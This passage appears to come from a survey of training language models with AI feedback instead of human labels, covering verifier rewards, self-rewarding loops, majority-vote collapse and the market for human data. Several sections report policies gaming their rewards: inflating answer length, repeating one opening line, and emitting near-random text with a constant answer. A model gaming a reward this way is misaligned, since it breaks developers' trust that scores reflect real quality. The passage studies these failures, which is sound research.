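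Some of the benefit did not depend on the verifier's training. In another experiment, a verifier with random weights still produced a policy that beat its starting model in 55.8% of comparisons, compared with 70.0% for the best trained verifier.

This kind of reward has a built-in limit. Write π for the policy and v for the verifier. If we add up the logarithms over a whole answer, the average reward is

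average reward = −KL(π, v) − H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The reward rises as the policy becomes more like the verifier and as its answers become less varied. Taken to the extreme, the best policy would always write the one answer that the verifier finds most probable. Gorbett and Shirazi recognise this danger, and did not see it in their experiments, but they did not test long training runs.

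An excellent answer loses reward if the verifier assigns it a low probability. The method is therefore a cheap way to bring a small model closer to a better one, and people still contribute indirectly, through the instruction data used to train the verifier. It offers little help to a developer whose policy is already as good as any available verifier.

### Labels that follow from how the answers were made

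A developer can make one answer worse on purpose and label the other as better, without asking a model to compare them. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a question from a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better. They made more than 27,000 pairs this way and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter judge that could look up evidence with search tools before choosing.

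The judge chose correctly on 91.3% of new pairs made in the same way, compared with 63.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools. On two established benchmarks it averaged 78.5%, while a rival judge trained on 420,000 examples averaged 78.1%. So its large lead appeared only on pairs like those in its training data. The judge may have learned to recognise answers written from a document, which are usually but not always better. One general model, DeepSeek-V3.1, picked the medical answer labelled as better only 33% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Either confident but unsupported answers badly misled it, or some of the labels were wrong.

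Changing one detail at a time makes a label easier to trust. Li, He and colleagues (October 2026) applied this to generated video in *IsoVRBench*. They cut a video into six segments and shuffled them, froze frames to make the motion stutter, changed one attribute in the prompt, or generated the video again with fewer processing steps. Three of their eight changes replaced the generator with a weaker one. People checked 45 pairs for each kind of change and agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time on average.

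The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 160,000 such pairs and compared it with VideoReward, which has the same design but learned from a larger set of human labels. They also trained VideoReward further on the edited pairs. The table shows how often each model matched human preferences on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human labels | Edited pairs | Human labels, then edited pairs |
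|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

The edited pairs beat human labels on one benchmark and trailed on three. The largest gap in favour of human labels was on MJ-Bench-Video, where it amounted to six of only 116 pairs. A model can also score well on these benchmarks without judging the videos well. On those the researchers examined, knowing which two generators had made the videos was enough to predict 74% to 78% of the labels.

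Li, He and colleagues then trained a video generator against each reward model and asked people to compare the results. The reward model trained on edited pairs had trailed on most benchmarks, but its generator won the most comparisons, at 55.4%. The generator won 51.2% when the reward model was trained on both kinds of label, and 43.3% when it was trained on human labels alone.

One reason may be that human labels had left VideoReward barely able to detect some obvious faults. It detected shuffled segments only 60.8% of the time, whereas people always did. Two ordinary videos differ in many ways, and people's choices between them rarely depend on the order of events. The edited pairs taught the importance of order directly. But a developer can build such pairs only for faults that somebody has thought of and can produce at will. Nobody knows, for example, how to remove only what makes a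 eulogy moving.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. The video experiment suggests that this can mislead them, and Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found the same with image captions. They trained a very small scoring layer on top of a fixed vision-language model, using captions with one fact altered, such as the colour of a fence. They then split these captions into two groups and trained a separate scorer on each. The scorers had similar accuracy on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 percentage points in how well they detected descriptions of things that weren't in the picture.

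They also retrained the scoring layer on the policy's own captions, using automatic checks to supply the labels. Selecting captions with this version reduced invented details by 5.1 points compared with the original captioning models. But its scores fell on every reward-model benchmark, because it had become better at finding this policy's mistakes and worse at the general comparisons the benchmarks use.

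The most thorough study of this question is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The researchers trained language models to write short stories, whose quality can't be checked automatically, and compared two kinds of judge. A reasoning judge writes out its thoughts before choosing the better of two stories, while an answer-only judge chooses immediately.

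The human preferences came from Reddit, where readers had voted on stories written for the same prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of these stories, treating the one with more votes as better. The resulting model, called the gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 more pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

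To train a policy, the researchers had it write two stories for each prompt and asked a judge to choose between them, once in each order. They dropped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out and used the rest for DPO, with new stories from the latest policy at each step. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with those of other policies. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

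On fixed pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges of the same size. In training, however, answer-only judges usually produced better policies. This table shows by how much the best policy trained by an answer-only judge outperformed the best one trained by a reasoning judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
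|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The interval includes zero in three settings, so the evidence is weaker than the seven-to-one count suggests. The intervals also don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

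Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains when training went on too long. They fell 130 points on average from their best rating to their last, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. With both policy and judge at 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. Gao and colleagues measured the same divergence between proxy and gold reward in 2022.

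Even among reasoning judges, the more accurate judge did not always train the better policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge saved after 250 training steps was 79.2% accurate, yet it trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

Raychev and colleagues do not claim to know why. Their reasoning judges were rewarded for correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning, so they may have learned arguments that worked on human-written stories but failed on stories written by the policy. The reasoning judges were also trained with reinforcement learning and the others with ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training method.

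Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the best rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Doubling the size of the policy and keeping the smaller judge gave only slightly more, 1,736. For reasoning judges, the gains stopped at a smaller size, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the largest. A developer could therefore improve this kind of training by using a bigger judge, without new human labels. Larger reward models also helped in the 2022 experiment.

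Training the judge also helped. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge peaked at 476 points, while one trained with the same judge after it had been trained on the gold labels peaked at 961. Here, a general model's judgments of stories were no substitute for labels derived from readers. The comparison is a little circular because the gold judge that produced the ratings also supplied the labels used to train the better judge.

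The same circularity affects the main result. The gold judge answers without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the other judges, so its preferences may resemble those of the answer-only judges for reasons unrelated to good writing. It was trained on votes about human-written stories, and nobody has checked whether its preferences match readers' on stories written by a heavily trained policy.

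As a partial check, the researchers had another, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the settings that used a 4-billion-parameter policy. It chose the stories from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm an advantage. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the gold judge's ratings imply that answer-only training should have won about 69% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40. With 14-billion-parameter judges, they imply about 82%, and it won 25 of 40. Even with such small samples, the gold judge's ratings and the larger model's choices clearly differ on the size of the lead.

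Raychev and colleagues also found that, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same opening line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, so it could not detect that the policy started almost every story the same way.

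## What happens when models keep learning from models' judgements?

In most of the previous section's experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. A developer can also have a model judge its own answers, train it on the ones it prefers, and use the resulting model to judge the next batch. The judge may then improve along with the policy, or each round may pass its mistakes on to the next.

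### A model that judges its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early loop of this kind. They argued that human performance may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a reward model can't improve if developers freeze it before training the policy.

They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written those judgements, and the researchers kept only the ones that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

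1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, using five criteria such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length relative to round 1 |
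|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (seed examples only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Round 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Round 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

Only the second and third rounds used the model's own rewards. GPT-4 decided the wins, and it may favour answers from a close relative such as GPT-4 Turbo. But that bias would have lowered all three percentages, so it can't easily explain the rise. Answer length is a more serious concern, because it more than doubled and judges tend to rate long answers highly. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They too preferred the later rounds, but people can also favour long answers.

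The model's agreement with human rankings rose by three percentage points without any new judging examples. The test had only 541 examples, so some of that rise may be due to chance. The loop helped less with mathematics and reasoning, and the model's score on one school mathematics test fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, and they expected the gains to level off eventually.

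The loop also had some outside guidance, because in each round of training the researchers used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare successive versions and decide when to stop.

### Can the loop run for longer?

If the judge stops improving, the policy may stop too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore trains the model on its judging as well. The model compares its own judgements, and DPO makes the better ones more likely. The table gives win rates for Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

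| Round | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

In the fourth round, the ordinary loop gained only 0.6 points, while the loop that also trained the judge gained 4.0. Answer length hardly changed in either, so this is better evidence of real improvement than the 2024 experiment with Llama 2. However, this experiment covered only four rounds, and a language model evaluated the answers.

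Other models trained on their own judgements declined sooner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that when a Llama 3 model judged its own answers, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8% in the second round, then fell to 16.9% in the third. The paper's own method, which scores an answer by how much more likely DPO has made it, also declined in the third round. Both methods reused the same prompts in every round, and the paper suggests that new prompts might have helped.

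*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adapts the loop to reasoning by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also reward itself without judging anything. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. The model can train on the test questions themselves, because the method doesn't require the correct answers.

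The early gains can be very large. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests from 23.0% to 45.9%. On one of the tests, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest. Because the model started with similar scores on easy and hard problems, it was probably losing marks for something other than mathematics, such as the format of its answers.

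*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked how three models' performance on individual problems changed during training. The models became more consistent at 44.5% of the problems, which they could already solve. They got worse at 21.6% and newly learned only 0.7%.

The last figure may overstate the damage. On one test, Lin and colleagues classed 53.8% of problems as degraded for a small Llama model, yet its score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had become unable to solve any of the degraded problems, it could have scored at most 46.2%. It must still have been able to solve many of them, though less reliably, unless the degraded share and the final score were measured at different points in training.

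### When most of the answers are wrong

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 60% of its samples, and the right answer in the other 40%. The wrong answer wins the vote, so training makes it more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of one full round from the exact solution in the first section:

p_new = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

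Here p is the share of samples with the most common answer, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. In the table, β is 1 and the reference model is reset after each round.

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.97 while accuracy falls from 40% to 3%. If the more common answer had been right, the reward would have risen by the same amount and accuracy would have reached 97%. The reward measures only agreement, so the developer can't use it to tell these cases apart. Real updates move only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues proved that they reach the same result if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

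Drawing more samples doesn't help. In this example, the right answer wins the vote by luck about 32% of the time with five samples, but only about 5% of the time with 65. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that more samples reduce the random variation in the vote but can't correct a model that usually gives the wrong answer. The paper's method makes training more cautious when a vote is close, and it matched or beat its strongest competitor in 24 of 30 settings. The paper also points out that a confident wrong majority generally can't be told apart from a right one without outside information.

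Close votes also cause trouble because of how updates are weighted. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) found that questions with little agreement produced both the least reliable labels and the largest updates. The advantage formula gives a rewarded answer more weight when few others earn the reward. This was useful when an automatic check had confirmed the rare answers, but with voting it gives the most weight to answers whose labels are most doubtful.

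Rewarding confidence directly has much the same effect, in that the answer that starts out more likely comes to dominate whether or not it is right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to its own answer. Under the exact solution, each round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 1, this squares the probabilities, so two answers at 60% and 40% move to about 69% and 31% after one round, and to about 84% and 16% after two.

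### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this kind of training long enough to see what happened after the gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three collections of mathematics problems, using the most common of its 32 answers to each problem as the label, and tested it on other problems. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training. On two of the collections, it roughly matched a model trained on the correct answers.

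On the third and hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This maximizes the reward when it depends only on agreement, since a model that always answers "1" always agrees with itself. Training on the correct answers instead continued to improve the model beyond that point.

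He and colleagues then tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the same large collection. With all five, performance improved early and then declined, but in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, but even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

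How long training stayed stable depended heavily on the starting model. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps and a pretrained Qwen model within 200, while a related Qwen model that had already learned to reason stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longest also gained most from training on correct answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a starting model by its time to collapse. Measuring this needs no answer key and used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs.

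### Why fewer problems are safer

He and colleagues also trained for 600 steps with different numbers of problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This is odd if training simply moves the model towards its own most common answer to each problem, because adding problems shouldn't then make its answers to any of them worse.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some changes to a model affect all its answers at once, such as a general preference for answering "2". Each problem supplies only a small part of the training signal for its own answer, and that part shrinks as the collection grows. But all the problems contribute to the shared preference. With a large collection, this preference has more time to grow before the answers to individual problems settle. In a simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

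N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

where N is the number of problems, δ is the size of the initial random bias, and λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem. G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²NG reached about 2.6. G is about 0.51 if the language model gives its most common answer 62% of the time. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the limit on N would then be around 500 problems, and halving λ would raise it to about 2,000. In the simplified model, collapse does not occur if the language model starts out more than about 79% sure of every answer.

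Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Removing the shared preference prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the mechanism. But the theory predicted the outcomes of individual runs no more accurately than a rule that always predicts collapse.

The limit on collection size makes majority voting better suited to adapting a model to a small test than to continued improvement. Lin and colleagues found a possible warning sign that can be detected without an answer key. The most common answers change often early in training, then stop changing before accuracy visibly falls. For a small Llama model, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the votes were still changing, but only 3.3% after they settled. A Qwen model's average over four tests rose from 42.3% to 45.5% when updates on risky problems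 were reduced or skipped and common minority answers received a small reward.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards still take the reward from the model's own answers. They can slow the loss of correct answers the model already gives, but can't supply correct answers it never gives.

### Does model feedback amplify a model's failures?

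A 2023 post on an online forum argued that training a model on its own outputs could amplify its existing failures, both in ability and in behaving as people intend. The post acknowledged that experiments until then had found more benefit than harm. It recommended that models help with feedback but that people make the final judgement.

Later experiments largely support the argument when a model is trained on a single question. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In two cases it moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in one it moved from a right answer to a wrong one.

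But amplifying errors on some questions didn't always make the model worse at others. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems where the starting model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was correct, yet the model's scores on two other mathematics tests had improved. This may be because its most common answers on those tests were right more often, so becoming more consistent helped.

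These experiments measured mathematical accuracy, so they provide little evidence about the other half of the argument, which concerned behaviour. Yuan and colleagues left safety testing of their loop to later work.

### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

Using a different model as the judge may help, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the policy's. Gorbett and Shirazi trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with three kinds of reward that need no labels.

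| Source of the reward | Wins against the starting model | Wins against Qwen's own instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own certainty | 58.0% | 16.0% |
| A copy of the starting model | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| A larger Gemma model | 70.0% | 34.0% |

The first result is barely better than the 55.8% from a verifier with random weights. The Gemma verifier did best, but it was both from another family and about eight times the policy's size. A Qwen verifier three times the policy's size did no better than the copy, which suggests that family matters. The experiment can't show how much it matters, because it didn't include a Qwen verifier as large as the Gemma one.

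Even judges from several families can share weaknesses. If four judges each approved 10% of wrong answers, and their mistakes were independent, all four would approve only one wrong answer in 10,000. Rentschler and Roberts combined four judges: the Qwen policy itself and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. This did not prevent collapse, so the judges' mistakes must have overlapped a good deal. Training also pushed the policy towards the mistakes they shared, so agreement on ordinary answers is a poor measure of how independent the judges are.

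A related problem, preference leakage, can occur when the judge also generated some of the policy's training data. The policy learns the judge's patterns from that data, and the judge may then reward them as signs of quality. The final test carries the same risk if the model that supplied the rewards also scores it. Gorbett and Shirazi reduced this risk by scoring the test with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which had supplied rewards.

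### What can stop the decline?

A small number of known answers can prevent much of the damage. Shafayat and colleagues set aside about 174 problems with correct answers, 1% of the large collection, and used them to stop training near the peak. Rentschler and Roberts got a more lasting benefit by showing their judge correct answers during training.

Known answers from other problems can help too. *TRUER* (2026) uses a limited set of labelled problems to train a model that corrects majority-vote rewards, giving extra weight to cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. It improved on ordinary voting in every configuration tested, though training on the correct answers was still better. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used an outside tool check to change how the votes counted. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.9% to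 48.8%, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

Shafayat and colleagues also found remedies that needed no correct answers. Keeping the starting model's labels throughout training made the run much more stable without lowering its peak. Training on only the third of problems with the strongest initial agreement delayed the collapse and eventually performed as well as training on the whole collection with correct answers. These methods stop the reward from drifting with the policy, but they still depend on the starting model being right about most of the questions where its answers agree strongly.

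A model may also be better at checking answers than producing them. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct, and this judgement was the reward.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%. In a run that started from a pretrained model, the judge became less accurate around step 200 as the policy tried to exploit it, then recovered. The pretrained model learned with one wording of the checking question but not with another, so an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Rentschler and Roberts's model also judged its own answers but eventually collapsed, perhaps because its school mathematics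 problems offered no such easy check.

### Why selection matters for model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each generation learns from text written by the one before, an effect known as model collapse. This happens partly because rare material disappears by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts is about a rare disease. A set of 1,000 generated texts has a 37% chance of containing none about it, and a new model trained only on that set may never mention the disease.

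Ding describes this as related to the collapse of self-rewarded training but distinct from it. Shafayat and colleagues call it an open question how far the earlier findings apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and discourages others instead of copying them all. Selection can make the next model better than the last. If a filter decides which answers the next model learns from, and that model reproduces the filtered mixture, then

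new odds = old odds × (share of right answers kept / share of wrong answers kept)

where the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Suppose half the answers are right, and the filter keeps 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The odds double in every round, so accuracy rises to 67%, 80% and then 89%, although the filter makes many mistakes. If it keeps 40% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to 44%, 39% and 34%.

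The filter must therefore keep right answers more often than wrong ones, even as the answers change, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. A majority vote is an extreme filter that keeps only the most common answer to each question, so it can help a lot on some questions and do a lot of harm on others.

Filtering for correctness doesn't protect variety. If a problem has two correct solutions, one common and one rare, the rare one can still disappear by chance. Shafayat and colleagues list mixing in data from outside the loop as one remedy for model collapse. In the disease example, if 100 of the 1,000 texts in each round came from people who still wrote about the disease at the original rate, a lost topic would have about a 10% chance of returning each round.

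## What human input do developers still use?

Developers can combine human labels, automatic checks and AI feedback in one training run. Their technical reports show roughly which parts of training still involve people, and the accounts of companies that sell human data show what developers pay for.

### Reward sources in four open models

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 on general requests partly with a reward model fitted to another language model's judgements. For R1's successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped reward models that output a single score, noting that they traditionally need extensive human labelling. Simple rules and test cases still score the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, DeepSeek prepared tasks with rubrics and had the model judge its own attempts, using reinforcement learning to improve both its judging and its answers.

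This resembles the self-rewarding loops in the previous section, but DeepSeek also used what it calls "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It reports better performance with this approach, but in that passage it doesn't give the number of annotations or the result of training without them. Even a very small set could matter a great deal, since correct answers on 1% of the prompts largely prevented collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment.

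The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a similar approach with its one-trillion-parameter model, *Kimi K2* (2025). According to a summary of the paper, the developers first used a mix of open-source and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge answers. The model then compared its own answers in pairs against several sets of rubrics, one of them written by people. During training, the developers kept updating the judge with results from tasks that could be checked automatically, so they were relying on those results to help it judge answers that no program could check.

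*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models unrelated to Moonshot's. To build the largest, the developers trained separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following, then merged them into one model. During training, each expert worked in an environment such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome.

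Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to get stuck repeating themselves. To correct this, the developers built preference pairs from the models' own repetitive outputs.

| Model | Where labels came from | What scores the policy's work |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Another language model, for helpfulness | Automatic checks for reasoning, reward models for general requests |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Open-source and in-house preference datasets | Automatic checks, and the policy itself using rubrics |
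| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | A "minimal set" of human annotations | Automatic checks, and the policy itself using rubrics |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | Two small models' own repetitive outputs | A verifier in each of five areas |

In these accounts, human preference labels have a much smaller role than they had for InstructGPT, but the accounts don't show that developers have stopped using human input. People may have written the rubrics, chosen the tasks or labelled the in-house datasets. K2-Horizon's training overview mentions no human preference labels, but it does mention a final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations, which people could have helped to produce.

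It is also hard to say how much of the training uses each source. DeepSeek disclosed how many of R1's final training steps used preference-based rewards, but its account of DeepSeek-V4's training gives no comparable figure.

### Human input that arrives through other models

DeepSeek-V4's last stage makes human input harder still to trace. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, then used them to teach a single student. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for every token towards the probabilities of the specialists. The student minimises

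loss = w₁ · KL(π, π₁) + w₂ · KL(π, π₂) + …

where π is the student, π₁ and π₂ are specialists, and each w is the weight DeepSeek gives to one of them. With a single specialist, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the specialist's exactly. This avoids a danger in Gorbett and Shirazi's reward, which in the extreme favours a policy that always writes the other model's most probable answer.

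This stage needs no new human labels because the specialists provide all the guidance. But if human annotations shaped a specialist, they also influence the student, and counting only the labels used in the final stage would miss that influence.

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for training models are HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, from the NVIDIA team that develops the Nemotron models. Lambert also says that many new teams avoid collecting human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead.

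Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models. OpenAI, for example, has not published how it trained GPT-6 Astra. Public evidence is better on what the developers of closed models buy.

### The market for human data

The best-documented seller of human input is Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers to evaluate models' answers and produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document reported by The Information and cited in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue, or roughly $560 million, came from developers of foundation models.

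Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed a revenue run rate of $2 billion, double the figure from four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. A run rate projects recent revenue over a year, so it can be far above what a company has earned. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, and the company pays them more than $4 million a day.

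Other sellers have grown quickly too. Inc. Russia, citing a TechCrunch report based on an unnamed source, puts micro1's annual run rate at $500 million, up from $100 million eight months earlier. The company keeps $150 million to $200 million of that after paying contractors. Handshake passed a run rate of $1 billion earlier in 2026.

Chinese developers also buy from American labelling firms. The six biggest together pay them roughly $500 million a year, according to a Forbes report relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor plans to open an Asian office, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to two unnamed people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, has claimed that the effect of such sales is already visible in the quality of Moonshot's Kimi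 K3, though he competes with the firms he was criticising.

### From comparisons to tasks and environments

Data companies once mostly labelled text and images. Demand has since moved towards tasks, training environments and verifiers, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("The Ferocious AI Data Companies"). An environment is a simulated workplace, and a verifier checks the result. For example, an accountant might help build a copy of a company's ledger that contains a duplicate payment, and a program that checks whether the model found it.

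Unlike a preference label, the accountant's work stays useful as the policy changes, as a reference answer to a mathematics problem does. But the developer needs harder tasks once the policy always finds the duplicate.

Records of real work are also valuable. Unnamed people in the industry told 硅星人 that a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of someone doing a work task for around 10,000 yuan. The founder of one profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend suggested he sell his data instead.

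Lambert similarly writes that, apart from preference labels, human data now goes mainly into prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do. Some researchers expect training environments to replace human feedback in certain cases, and Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that designs them, in July 2026. But experts at Mercor still spend time judging models' answers. EconoTimes notes that the $500 million estimate for Chinese labs has no separate figure for environments.

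Some revenue in this market involves very little human work. Micro1 sells automatically generated data, including video descriptions. It can also sell the same dataset to several customers, with a gross margin of 80% to 90%. The revenue of "human data" companies therefore overstates how much people contribute, and it doesn't show whether their contribution was necessary.

### Learning from users' reactions

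Users also give unpaid feedback. A user who asks for a cake recipe without eggs, gets one with eggs, and replies "I said no eggs" has judged the answer. Companies collect clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Lambert notes that developers may use such choices for training or only to evaluate their models.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on people's ordinary replies to chatbots. They started with WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and had the language model gpt-oss-120b classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request.

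To find more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. They also reclassified 12,310 unclear cases in which the user had reacted well to a nearby answer on a similar subject. They discarded the remaining unclear cases, which left 186,000 answers on a four-level scale: explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4).

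The reward model learns from single answers, so it needs no pairs. It estimates the probability that the user's reaction, y, was above each of the first three levels, and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6. This is the average reaction the reward model predicts, so it is meaningful on its own, unlike a score from the Bradley-Terry model.

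Peng and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight conventional reward models of up to 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the highest score among those eight on each test.

| Test | WildReward 4B | WildReward 8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.6 | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 82.0 | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 77.0 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
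| RM-Bench, hard | 68.6 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
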